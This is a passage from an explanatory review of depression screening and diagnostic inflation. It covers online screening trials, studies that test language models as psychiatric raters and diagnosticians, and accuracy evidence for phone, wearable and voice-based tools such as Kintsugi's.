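About half the people with probable disorders at the start had recovered by the follow-up, and most cases at follow-up were new. A single screening would therefore refer to care many people who would have recovered anyway, and miss most of those who became ill later. Rona and colleagues did not assess overdiagnosis, but they warn that the American military's programme, which requires a face-to-face interview after screening, would probably get more people into treatment, many of whom might have short-lived symptoms and not need it.

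### Online screening with automated feedback

DISCOVER, the closest trial to a consumer screening app, recruited people across Germany for an online study of stress and wellbeing. *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening* reports the main results. Of 4,878 people who completed the PHQ-9 online, 1,178 scored 10 or more, had no recent diagnosis of depression and entered the trial. One group received no feedback on their result. A second group read that they had significant symptoms and should see a professional. A third got the same advice, adapted to their own symptoms, treatment preferences and home area.

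Six months later, average PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 3.4 points without feedback, 3.5 with standard feedback and 3.7 with tailored feedback. The differences could easily be due to chance, and similar numbers in each group had sought help or started treatment. People who join a study with high scores tend to have lower ones later, partly because depression often lifts and partly because some happened to answer on a bad day. A developer that looked only at its own users might credit its app with the whole 3.7-point drop, even though scores fell almost as much without feedback.

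Feedback may have made so little difference because 87% of the participants already thought, before they saw any result, that they were or might be depressed. A tool that inferred depression from phone data might surprise more people, but DISCOVER cannot show whether that would help them. The trial also randomised people after they had screened positive, so it tested the feedback rather than the whole screening programme.

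A second analysis, *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (2025), comes closer than any other trial here to measuring inflation. Interviewers telephoned the 948 participants within a few days of the screening and reached 820, of whom 306 (37%) did not have major depression. This share of false positives is much smaller than in the worked example of a general practice, probably because depressed people are more likely to volunteer for a study of stress.

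The researchers then asked participants six months later whether a professional had diagnosed them with depression or burnout, and whether they had started therapy or medication. The published rates use everyone interviewed as the denominator, which puts misdiagnosis below 5%. Only the false positives could be misdiagnosed by this definition, however, and among them the rates are higher:

| | No feedback | Standard feedback | Tailored feedback |
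|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 109 | 102 | 95 |
| Later reported a diagnosis | 11 (10%) | 13 (13%) | 11 (12%) |
| Later started treatment | 24 (22%) | 19 (19%) | 21 (22%) |

Within six months, about one in nine people with false positive results reported a diagnosis, and about one in five started treatment. Some of these diagnoses and treatments may not have been mistakes, because people could have become depressed after the interview or needed help for burnout or anxiety. But both were about as common among people who never saw their result as among those who did. Feedback alone therefore did not noticeably increase diagnoses among people with false positive results, which counts against the inflation hypothesis.

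The numbers are too small to show whether standard feedback affects misdiagnosis. The data are compatible with anything from a 41% fall to nearly a threefold rise. Participants had also not sought a depression test, and people who do might be more likely to take the result to a doctor.

The trial found one possible harm. After a month, suicidal thoughts had become more frequent in 12.3% of people given standard feedback, 8.1% of those given tailored feedback and 6.4% of those given none. By six months, neither feedback group differed clearly from the group given none. The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them, so the one-month result may be due to chance. Ignoring it would still be reckless in an app that sends such messages to millions of people without human monitoring.

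In another German trial, patients in 64 general practices completed the PHQ-9 electronically in the waiting room. The software sent the result to the GP, to both the GP and the patient, or to neither. Neither kind of feedback reduced the severity of depression compared with no feedback. According to Sensible Medicine, scores tended to improve in all three groups.

None of these trials used AI. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to AI-based depression screening and then measured whether their mental health improved. Lang and colleagues extended the Canadian search for trials to January 2025, and the guideline still relies on three trials, all of which used ordinary questions. An AI tool might do better by spotting episodes sooner or choosing a better moment to offer help. But greater accuracy would not be enough if people did not act on what they learned, as happened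 in DISCOVER and the military trial.

### Harms the trials did not count

No trial directly measured whether screening caused overdiagnosis or overtreatment. The clinician summary of the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (update)* lists other outcomes missing from its three trials: false positives, stigma, suicidality, daily functioning, time lost from work or school, and a diagnostic interview at follow-up. Of the 17 trials in the American review, only the Hong Kong trial reported on harms, and it recorded no adverse events.

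Each panel inferred the harms of screening from indirect evidence. O'Connor and colleagues found no sign that screening worsened the trials' main outcomes, and judged with moderate certainty that it does little or no harm. But a person can take an unnecessary antidepressant for a year without scoring worse on a depression questionnaire. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care reasoned that screening would lead to unnecessary referrals and some overdiagnosis, because false positives outnumber true positives in the accuracy data. That is plausible, but the accuracy data cannot show how many false positives end in a diagnosis.

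Evidence from Britain suggests that the share of positive screens leading to a diagnosis or prescription can be low. Between 2006 and 2013 the government paid GPs to screen for depression. Thombs and colleagues report that practices had to screen almost 1,000 patients for each new diagnosis and almost 700 for each new antidepressant prescription, or roughly seven diagnoses and ten prescriptions for every 7,000 patients. If even one in ten of those patients had screened positive, GPs must have dismissed or never followed up nearly all of the 700 flags. The payments therefore caused little diagnostic inflation, though the screening probably did not find many missed cases either. Prescriptions also outnumbered diagnoses, so counting only diagnoses would have missed some of the treatment that followed screening.

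A trial could measure overdiagnosis by counting the diagnoses in both groups and following everyone's health. If the screened group had more diagnoses and no better health, the extra diagnoses would not have helped on average. But the trial would have to be very large. Suppose screening adds 40 diagnoses per 1,000 people, and eight of those 40 people recover only because of treatment. The share of people with depression at follow-up might then fall from 10% to 9.2%. Researchers would need more than 20,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. The heart trial had about 500, so it could have missed a benefit of that size.

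## Controlled tests of language models as psychiatric raters

None of the screening trials used AI, but many researchers have tested how AI models rate people's accounts of their distress. Most of this work uses large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers give a model an interview transcript, a case description or a social media post, ask for a rating or a diagnosis, and compare the answer with a questionnaire, a clinical interview or other people's judgement. These tests can show whether a model tends to report too much or too little illness, and how much that depends on its set-up, but they do not follow patients afterwards.

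### Equal accuracy, different numbers flagged

In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) tested 11 downloadable models, all released in 2024 or 2025. Lin varied the wording of the instructions, the part of the conversation each model read and the method of turning its answers into a score. The 880 resulting combinations, which Lin calls raters, each estimated PHQ-8 scores from the same 189 interviews, in which adults talked to an animated interviewer. The participants had filled in the PHQ-8 themselves beforehand, and 30% had scored 10 or more. A rater flagged anyone whose score it estimated at 10 or more.

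Two of the models had almost the same AUC in their typical set-ups, but AUC measures only how well a model ranks people. The table shows how each would classify 100 people like those in the study.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Flagged, of the 30 who scored 10 or more | 16 | 29 |
| Flagged, of the 70 who scored below 10 | 8 | 51 |
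| PPV | 67% | 36% |

If both models kept their sensitivity and specificity in a group of 1,000 people, 50 of whom would score 10 or more, Qwen2.5 would flag about 135 and Mistral about 740.

The difference comes from what Lin calls the offset, the average amount by which a rater overestimates people's PHQ-8 scores. Suppose one model gives three people scores of 4, 7 and 12, and another gives the same people 9, 12 and 17. Both put them in the same order, so their AUCs are equal, but the first flags one person and the second flags two. Across the 880 raters, the offset accounted for 91% of the variation in the share of people flagged. Near the middle of the range, raters flagged another 13 people per 100 for each extra point of overestimation. Lin acknowledges that part of this relationship is built in, because the offset and the share flagged are calculated from the same scores. Even so, the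 curve fitted to these interviews predicted the share flagged in 86 new ones almost as well.

Lin's raters all used the same threshold, but the share of participants they flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, and some of the causes were trivial. Half the letter-based set-ups had the model answer A for "not at all" and D for "nearly every day". Reversing the letters typically changed the share flagged by 21 percentage points, and in one case by 85. Telling the models to count only symptoms that a participant had explicitly reported typically lowered the share by 27 points. Running Qwen2.5 7B in a compressed form on different software changed about a fifth of its decisions. A routine software update could therefore change how many patients a clinic flags without anyone intending it, whereas a developer who lowers a threshold knows that more people will be flagged.

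These differences affected people with few symptoms as well as borderline cases. The raters split evenly on whether one participant with a PHQ-8 score of 5 was positive. Among raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two chosen at random disagreed on an average of 40% of participants, and 35% of these raters flagged the typical participant with a score of 4 or less. Among participants below the real threshold, those who had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress or who talked more were flagged more often than their PHQ-8 scores would predict.

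Lin deliberately included a wide range of set-ups, some of them poor, which makes the disagreement higher than it would be among carefully chosen tools. Disagreement fell to 12% among the 75 raters whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70. But a buyer who saw only an AUC could not tell which raters these were.

### What 40 labelled people could repair

Lin then tried a simple correction, using the PHQ-8 scores of 40 participants to adjust each rater's threshold until it flagged about the same share of them as the questionnaire did. Among the remaining participants, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. The share flagged was typically within 7 percentage points of the share who were positive on the questionnaire.

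Moving the threshold corrected how many people were flagged better than it corrected which people were flagged. It cannot change the order in which a model ranks patients, and the raters ranked them differently. When Lin set the better raters to flag equal numbers of people, any two still disagreed about 18% of participants, and about 30% of the people flagged by one rater were not flagged by the other. In a clinic with 30 assessment appointments for 100 patients, replacing one rater with another would give about nine of those appointments to different people.

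Greater agreement also did not always mean better screening. One method of recalibration cut disagreement to 16%, but its typical sensitivity was only 42%, so it missed more than half of the people with positive questionnaires. Another method aimed for 80% sensitivity and achieved 78%, with disagreement at 27%. To choose between them, a clinic has to decide how bad a missed case is.

Not every correction worked in a new setting. Lin applied the corrections from the first interviews to the 86 new ones, which used a fully automatic interviewer and automatic transcripts. Subtracting each rater's old offset reduced the typical share flagged from 51% to 23%, well below the 34% who were positive on the questionnaire. Reusing the adjusted thresholds worked better, giving 37%.

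The PHQ-8 is a questionnaire that stands in for a diagnosis and overestimates depression, so a clinic that matched a model to it would reproduce the overestimate. Forty structured interviews would be a better target, but if 5% of the practice's patients were depressed, only about two of the forty people interviewed would be, which is too few to set a threshold.

Lin's results may not hold for stronger models. The largest of the 11 had about 21 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards, and none wrote out any reasoning before answering. In the study, larger models ranked people better but were no better calibrated. No clinician rated the transcripts, so nobody knows whether psychiatrists would have agreed with each other more than the models did.

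### Extra diagnoses in textbook cases

Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, asked models for diagnoses instead of scores. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released between 2022 and 2024, cases from a teaching book that accompanies the DSM. When simply asked for diagnoses, GPT-4o gave 77% of the book's diagnoses (its sensitivity), but only 40% of the diagnoses it gave were in the book (its PPV). It therefore gave about three wrong diagnoses for every two right ones.

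The researchers then used decision trees from a DSM handbook, which doctors follow to rule conditions in or out. They turned each tree into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted long enough, and the model's answers determined the path to a diagnosis (Dolan, 2026, *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*). GPT-4o's PPV rose to 65% and its sensitivity fell to 71%. For every 100 diagnoses in the book, the trees removed roughly 75 wrong diagnoses and six right ones. This is an improvement unless missing a diagnosis is more than about 13 times as bad as adding a false one. The fall in sensitivity was not statistically significant for GPT-4o, but Sarma and colleagues found a significant fall in four of their six experiments.

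A second study by the same group, *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (June 2026), tested four models from 2025 on 106 cases, for which the book gives 163 diagnoses in total. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro, are reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering. The researchers also added a self-check, in which a model compared its diagnoses in pairs and decided whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the other.

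| Model | Diagnoses given | Right | Wrong | Wrong diagnoses removed by self-check | Right diagnoses removed by self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 257 | 124 | 133 | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 233 | 125 | 108 | 36 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 213 | 127 | 86 | 19 | 6 |
| o3-pro | 183 | 135 | 48 | 8 | 9 |

Averaged across cases, positive predictive value (PPV) ranged from 0.53 for Gemini 2.5 Flash without the self-check to 0.78 for o3-pro with it. Reasoning and self-checking each improved PPV significantly, and neither significantly changed sensitivity, which stayed between 0.73 and 0.82. Developers can therefore reduce these models' tendency to give extra diagnoses without missing many more disorders. The self-check helped the weakest model most. For o3-pro, it removed slightly more right diagnoses than wrong ones, so a safeguard that helps one model may be of little use for another.

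One of the 106 cases described a person with no disorder, and every model gave that person a diagnosis. The set-up made it hard for the models to do otherwise. According to Sarma and colleagues, the instructions introduced every case, including this one, as a patient with "one or more psychiatric DSM-5-TR diagnoses". The self-check could not correct the error because it stopped once a single diagnosis remained.

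The other 105 people were all ill, so neither study can estimate specificity. An extra diagnosis for someone with bipolar disorder may lead to a drug they do not need, but that is a different mistake from telling a healthy person they are ill. A model that always found one plausible disorder could do well on these cases and still be useless for screening. The case descriptions are also fuller and tidier than what a GP usually has. Karthik Sarma told Dolan that he would expect much worse performance in the real world.

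*Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Chinese model, GLM-4-Plus, on real records from Chinese psychiatric services. The models were less reliable for uncommon disorders, and less accurate for adolescents and young adults than for other patients. Young people are among the patients health services most want to assess faster.

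### One diagnosis or several

A model can give extra diagnoses because it is uncertain when to stop adding them. *MentalBench* (Song, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 24,750 invented cases covering 23 disorders. Psychiatrists helped to turn the DSM's criteria into a set of linked rules, which software used to generate the cases. In some cases, the symptoms fitted two disorders and the correct answer named both. In others, a further detail ruled one out. A model got credit only if its answer matched the correct one exactly.

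| Model (year of release) | Correct when two diagnoses fit | Correct when one fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 53% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (2024) | 53% | 18% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 40% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 35% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 22% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 15% | 75% |

The downloadable models, Gemma and Qwen, tended to keep diagnoses that they should have ruled out, while the newer commercial models often chose one diagnosis when the evidence supported two. Keeping extra diagnoses can cause inflation even if the number of people diagnosed stays the same, because each person's health record lists more disorders. On this evidence, the downloadable models carry the greater risk of inflation. But naming a single disorder too soon, as a commercial model might, is not a cautious approach, since a good clinician would ask more questions.

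The wording of the task made a large difference here too. When Song and colleagues specified in the prompt that only one answer was correct, all the models did well on the cases where one diagnosis fitted. The models could distinguish between the disorders, but could not reliably determine how many to diagnose, and that number is not known in advance for real patients.

Another group of cases imitated patients describing their problems in their own words. Song and colleagues gave these patients fewer symptoms than the DSM requires, such as three symptoms of depression instead of five, but still counted the disorder as the right answer. GPT-5.1 gave that answer in 90% of these cases. The reasoning is that real patients leave things out, so a doctor should suspect depression before hearing every symptom. That makes sense for testing whether a model can flag a possible disorder. However, every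 available answer was a disorder, so a model could not reply that the patient met the criteria for none of them. Training a model to give these answers would teach it a wider definition of depression than the DSM's.

### Distress in ordinary posts

Most people screened are not ill, and social media posts resemble their cases more closely than textbook cases do. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) collected 1,198 posts from six Reddit forums, one each for men, women, non-binary people, military veterans, mothers and fathers. They asked 321 people to rate the distress in the posts as none, mild, or moderate or worse. The combined rating from members of the forum's group, who knew which forum a post came from, served as the standard. Raters from outside the group saw only the text. The table compares the models, all from 2025, with these outsiders.

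| Rater | Rated distress too high | Rated distress too low |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 7B | 42% | 4% |
| Ministral-3 8B | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 23% | 15% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 19% | 20% |
| Human outsiders | 18% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10% | 34% |

The human outsiders rated distress too high about as often as too low, so a lack of inside knowledge does not explain why some models rated it too high. For posts that the communities judged to show no distress or mild distress, the downloadable models were right 31% to 44% of the time, and most of their wrong ratings were too high. The models' written explanations suggest possible reasons. Some based the severity level on an emotional phrase without accounting for the rest of the story, while others treated a problem as disrupting the writer's life when the post gave no sign of it. These explanations may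 not reflect how a model reached its answer.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also tended to rate these calmer posts too high, although GPT-5's errors balanced out overall. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, because a wrong rating can only be too high for a post with no distress and too low for a post in the top category. Any imprecise rater will therefore seem to exaggerate at the bottom and understate at the top, and GPT-5 did underrate 39% of the posts in the top category. The scale cannot explain the results for Olmo, which rated distress too high ten times as often as too low. Even in the calmer posts, Claude Opus 4 rated distress too low more often than too high (21% of ratings versus 16%).

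The researchers had chosen many posts with strong signs of distress, which could have exaggerated the models' errors, so they repeated the analysis on 240 posts drawn before that selection. The downloadable models and Gemini still rated distress too high more often than too low, though the downloadable models did so less often than before. GPT-5 rated distress too low slightly more often than too high, with 20% of its ratings too low and 14% too high.

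In all six forums, a downloadable model was less likely to rate distress too high when it was told which community a post came from and shown examples. But it also gave more ratings that were too low, which rose from 8% to 17% in the women's forum. The instructions seem to have worked partly like a change of threshold, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

A rating above the community's is not necessarily a false positive, because the readers were not clinicians and nobody assessed the people who wrote the posts. Some of the writers may have been more unwell than sympathetic readers could tell. Aquilina and colleagues present their results as a comparison with community judgement rather than with a diagnosis.

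### Models that miss illness

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) used a better standard for comparison, a structured clinical interview that all 555 participants had completed. In separate conversations, the participants had talked to clinicians about stressful and positive events in their lives. Five models read the transcripts of these conversations and decided whether each person had depression, an anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or any disorder at all. This was hard because the conversations had not covered symptoms directly. The models were Llama 3 and GPT-4o Mini (both 2024), GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini (both 2025), and a DeepSeek model whose version the researchers do not specify.

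GPT-4.1 Mini was 86% accurate for depression, the highest figure in the study. A program that called everyone healthy would have been 85% accurate, because 85% of the participants were not depressed. The same program would have been 73% accurate for anxiety disorders, compared with 72% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

To study the cases that GPT-4.1 Mini missed, Zhu and colleagues analysed the short explanation it wrote before each answer. They counted words about symptoms, difficulty functioning, and what they call protective context, such as coping well or having supportive friends. When the model missed an anxiety disorder or PTSD, its explanation contained more symptom words than when it detected the condition. Explanations for missed anxiety disorders also contained more words about coping and support, while those for missed depression contained fewer about difficulty functioning. The researchers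 interpret this as a sign that the model identified the symptoms but gave them less weight when the person seemed to be managing.

If so, the error is understandable. The DSM requires distress or impairment, and a model that ignored a person's ability to cope would diagnose too many people. But somebody can hold down a job, have good friends and still have PTSD. A screening tool that discounted that person's symptoms would miss people who hide their illness well.

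The word counts could have another explanation, because a model may also use symptom words when it rules out a disorder. If it writes "no nightmares, no flashbacks and no avoidance" to explain why it is not diagnosing PTSD, those three symptom words could be counted as evidence of illness. That would also fit the finding that more symptom words generally went with a negative answer for the three specific disorders. Zhu and colleagues warn that the model's explanations are not direct evidence of how it reached its decision.

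In the same study, GPT-4o Mini was right about whether participants had an anxiety disorder only 49% of the time. Since 27% of participants had one, missed cases could account for at most 27 of the 51 percentage points of error. The other 24 points or more must be false positives, so the model flagged at least about a third of the people without an anxiety disorder.

In *Patterns vs. Patients*, Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025) found that some models called ill people healthy. They gave 16 models and six experienced clinicians the life stories of seven Polish people, transcribed from interviews of about an hour. Three had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and relationships, three had narcissistic personality disorder, and one was healthy. Each model read every story three times, so it made 18 judgements of ill people. GPT-4o, from 2024, called them healthy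 10 times, GPT-4.1, from 2025, five times, and each version of GPT-5, also from 2025, two or three times. The clinicians made the same mistake in four of their 36 judgements of ill people, a rate close to GPT-5's, so only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 made it notably more often than clinicians.

In Drożdż and colleagues' study, the 16 models correctly called the healthy person healthy in 42 of 48 attempts. In Sarma and colleagues' second study, every model diagnosed a disorder in the one person who had none. The instructions probably explain much of this difference, because Drożdż and colleagues let the models give any diagnosis or none. Each study included only one healthy person, which is far too few for a firm conclusion.

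Among people who were ill, the models overdiagnosed some disorders and underdiagnosed others. They recognised borderline personality disorder in 98% of attempts, but also diagnosed it in people who did not have it. They recognised narcissistic personality disorder in only about 3% of attempts, compared with 33% for the clinicians. In 54 of their 336 answers they diagnosed avoidant personality disorder, which none of the seven people had. Drożdż and colleagues suggest that chatbots may rarely diagnose narcissistic personality disorder because developers train them to be agreeable. If they are right, the same model could inflate one diagnosis and deflate another, and neither error would be visible in its total number of diagnoses. The clinicians also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, which shows how hard it is to diagnose someone from a transcript alone.

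### Newer models that conduct the interview

Two studies from October 2026 tested newer models and had them ask the questions as well as interpret the answers. For *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), mainly at Google, trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small 2026 model, on simulated first appointments. They rewarded it for accurate diagnosis, good communication and safety. Psychiatrists then played patients in 60 scenarios, playing each scenario once with the trained model and once with the original. Other psychiatrists read the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them.

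They rated the trained model's list of possible diagnoses as appropriate in 68% of scenarios, compared with 33% for the original. One reason may be that the trained model asked much more, typically taking 60 turns in a conversation compared with the original's eight. The original also invented clinical details, which could include symptoms the patient had never mentioned, in five of its 60 conversations. The trained model did this once, though the difference could be due to chance.

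Most of the remaining safety failures were omissions. In 256 simulated conversations designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the original model underestimated the urgency of a serious risk in 30.5% of cases and the trained model in 12.9%. In a separate set of simulated appointments, the trained model left out at least one critical question 61% of the time. For a patient in danger, such an omission is more serious than an unnecessary referral. But these conversations tested whether a model would miss danger, so they do not measure how often it would raise a false alarm.

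The other study included many people who did not clearly need a diagnosis. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 OpenAI model, interview 101 adult volunteers in Iran by text. Two psychologists read each transcript and decided whether it supported a diagnosis. They agreed that 58 transcripts did not, either because the person did not seem to meet the criteria or because there was too little information.

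The researchers then ran all 101 transcripts through the same model in two ways. With fairly simple instructions, the model proposed a diagnosis for 31 (53%) of the 58 people for whom the psychologists had proposed none. When it looked up the ICD criteria and had to set out the supporting, conflicting and missing evidence before reaching a conclusion, it proposed a diagnosis for 19 of them (33%). For the other 43 people, the model's list included the psychologists' main choice 36 times in the simple version and 37 times in the structured one. As with the decision trees, the added structure removed many unsupported diagnoses, but this time with no overall loss of correct ones.

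A third is still a high rate, although people who volunteer for a psychiatric interview probably have more symptoms than the general public. The psychologists' decision to withhold a diagnosis also did not prove that someone was well. They had to rely on the model's questions, so they and the model could have missed the same illness. Mohammadi and colleagues intended the model's reports for experts to check, and did not show them to the participants. The psychologists had not seen the reports either when they made their decisions, so the study cannot show whether clinicians who read them would still have withheld a diagnosis from the same 58 people.

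## Accuracy studies of phone, wearable and voice tools

Digital phenotyping tools often start from data that people did not produce to describe their mood, such as a phone's location or pauses in speech, whereas a language model that rates a transcript works from what a person said about their life. Digital phenotyping tools need several steps to turn this data into a flag, and errors can enter at each one.

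### From a phone signal to a flag

The phone first collects raw signals, such as its location every few minutes, how much it moves, when the screen is on, the time between keystrokes and sometimes speech. Software then summarises these signals as features, such as hours of sleep, typing speed or the share of the day spent at home. To calculate time at home, a program might treat the place where the phone spends most nights as home and add up the hours it stays nearby.

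Next, a model combines the features into a score. The developer trains the model on people with both features and a label, which is usually a questionnaire score used in place of a diagnosis. Finally, the developer chooses a threshold, and the tool flags everyone whose model score reaches it.

*Ethical Dimensions of Digital Phenotyping Within the Context of Mental Healthcare* (D'Alfonso, Coghlan and colleagues, 2024) makes a cautious case for using digital phenotyping data in clinics. It describes a two-step inference, from the data to a behaviour and from the behaviour to a disorder. The first step can be wrong, since someone who starts using their phone in the middle of the night may have insomnia or may be watching football from another time zone.

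An accurate measurement of time at home can still lead to the wrong conclusion about depression. Suppose four people each spend 22 hours a day at home. One is depressed and has stopped seeing friends, another has lost his job and cannot afford to go out, the third looks after a mother with dementia, and the fourth is a teacher painting her kitchen during the holidays. Time at home alone cannot distinguish the depressed person from the other three. A tool that relied on it would also miss a depressed nurse who still goes to work, because she spends a normal amount of time at home.

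More data would help with some of these cases, such as the teacher, who will go out again when term starts. Poverty and caring duties are harder to separate from illness, because both make depression more likely. A model can therefore become more accurate by partly detecting poverty, but among people who are not depressed, it will then flag the poor more often than the rich.

Kua, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates*, found a similar problem in written text. They used essays that 7,226 British people had written at age 11 to predict which of them would have depressive symptoms at 23. The best text model had an AUC of 0.670 in the main comparison, while a simple formula using six facts about each child, including sex, father's social class and cognitive ability, reached 0.737. The trained models' scores partly reproduced those six facts, and the rest of the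 information in the scores predicted depression little better than chance. Phone tools may do better, because detecting current depression is much easier than forecasting it 12 years ahead from a child's essay. Their developers could still run the same comparison to find out whether the sensors add anything to basic facts about the user.

In *Can digital data diagnose mental health problems?*, Birk and Samuel (2020) object more broadly that digital data may represent social life poorly and that the algorithms may contain assumptions about what is normal.

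### The size and quality of the evidence

*Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* (Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 studies that relied on a phone's own sensors. The median study had 52 participants. Researchers mostly compared the phone data with clinical scales such as the PHQ-9, and only nine studies used diagnoses that a clinician had confirmed. Depression was the most common subject. Only one study looked at ADHD, which has a long waiting list in England.

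A sample of 52 gives only a rough estimate of specificity. If 40 participants are healthy and the tool leaves 34 of them unflagged, its specificity is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 93%. Screening 950 healthy people could then produce anywhere from 67 to 276 false positives.

Dumas and colleagues also found that researchers reported little about missing data. This is a serious gap because a phone that sits uncharged for days may belong to someone who is very unwell. Nickels and colleagues (2021) built their model only from weeks with all 34 features present, which left 1,013 weeks of data from 186 people. The model's AUC was 0.656, modestly better than chance.

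Tools that analyse language have been studied more. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 50 datasets in which researchers tried to detect depression from people's spoken or written words. On average, accuracy was 80%, sensitivity 76%, PPV 78% and AUC 0.79. The paper also cites an accuracy of about 89% for wearable devices.

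The language averages are probably too favourable. Fisher and colleagues took the best model from each study, and a team that tries many models on a small sample will usually find one that happens to fit it. In their wider review, 73 of 129 results came from the interviews with an animated character that Lin used, or from related collections. The extended version of those interviews has only 275 participants. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, cite evidence that many models built on these interviews get their accuracy from the interviewer's prompts rather than the participants' answers.

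Fisher and colleagues required researchers to test each model on data it had not learned from, but they accepted a held-back part of the same sample. Such a test can show that a model has not simply memorised its training examples, but not that it would work with different accents, different phones or another clinic's patients.

Their check for risk of bias could also count against a study for having a realistic sample. A study met one of the quality criteria if no group was more than ten times smaller than another. Where 5% of people are depressed, people without depression outnumber them 19 to 1, so a study with a realistic sample would fail this criterion. The other criteria covered sample size, testing on separate data and the use of a validated depression measure, but not whether the participants resembled the people a tool would screen.

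Other reviews report similar weaknesses. One of the narrower ones, *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, covers ten studies, and nearly 80% of the participants came from two sources: older Mandarin speakers at Chinese geriatric clinics and English-speaking students talking to a Romanian chatbot. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, Bleuze, Fort and colleagues (2026) reviewed 201 studies, most of which looked for depression in social media posts.

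For speech, *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning using speech samples in depression* reports an average sensitivity of 82% and specificity of 85%. These averages come from only eight studies, and small studies with poor results seemed less likely to be published. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, tested a speech model using data from a large American health organisation. They describe most earlier work as small pilot or feasibility studies in tightly controlled settings.

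Depression seems to affect speech. Song, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning*, list slower speech, longer pauses and a monotonous voice among the signs. No single sign is likely to be enough to detect it. In *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment*, the average pitch of depressed people was 1.82 hertz lower than that of other people. This difference was not statistically significant and is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between voices.

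### A voice tool outside its own sample

The American company Kintsugi built software that screens for depression using the sound of a person's voice, not their words. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, tested it on adults in the United States and Canada recruited through social media. Three of the five researchers worked for the company. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 and spoke for at least 25 seconds in answer to the question "How was your day?" The team trained the model on 10,442 people and tested it on 4,456 others from the same recruitment drive.

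Judged against a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, the tool had a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5%. Its PPV was 69.3%, but about 45% of the participants had high scores. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that this proportion is far above the 8.6% prevalence of major depressive episodes they cite for the United States, and that it raises the PPV.

Suppose instead that 86 of 1,000 people would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9:

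True positives = 71.3% of 86 = 61

False positives = 26.5% of 914 = 242

PPV = 61 ÷ (61 + 242) = 20%

The published accuracy figures leave out 920 people, about a fifth of the test group. Their scores fell in a middle range, where the tool recommends further evaluation instead of giving an answer. If ill and healthy people were equally likely to score in this range, about 206 of the 1,000 would get an uncertain result and 241 would be flagged. A clinic that followed up both groups would see 447 people to find the 66 (15%) with high PHQ-9 scores.

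Fewer still would have depression. In the general practice described at the start, 5% of patients were depressed but 18.5% scored 10 or more. If the voice tool gave everyone a definite answer, it would flag about 348 of every 1,000 such patients, and about 32 of those (9%) would be depressed, compared with 5% of patients chosen at random. This estimate assumes that the voice tool's errors are unrelated to the questionnaire's. The true PPV may be somewhat higher, because a depressed patient may sound more depressed than a tired new parent with the same score.

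The errors also differed between women and men. Among people with low PHQ-9 scores, the tool flagged 31% of women and 16% of men. Among those with high scores, it missed 26% of women and 41% of men. Women made up 69% of the test group but 78% of the false positives, according to the supplement by Mazur and colleagues. A clinic that relied on these flags could diagnose too many women and overlook depressed men.

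Mazur and colleagues chose thresholds for this version of Kintsugi's tool that kept both false positives and false negatives low, rather than favouring sensitivity, but they suggest higher sensitivity as a future aim. Their reason is that most people who meet the criteria for a depressive episode have mild to moderate symptoms, and many manage a mild episode without formal treatment. This is a strange reason to raise sensitivity because, if they are right, doing so would bring in more people who may gain little from a diagnosis.

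The company then sought authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through a route for new kinds of medical device. Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides for the agency's advisers, mentions a later study that compared the tool with a structured clinical interview, and refers to a minimum sensitivity and specificity of 75%. At that level, the PPV would be only 22% where prevalence was 8.6%.

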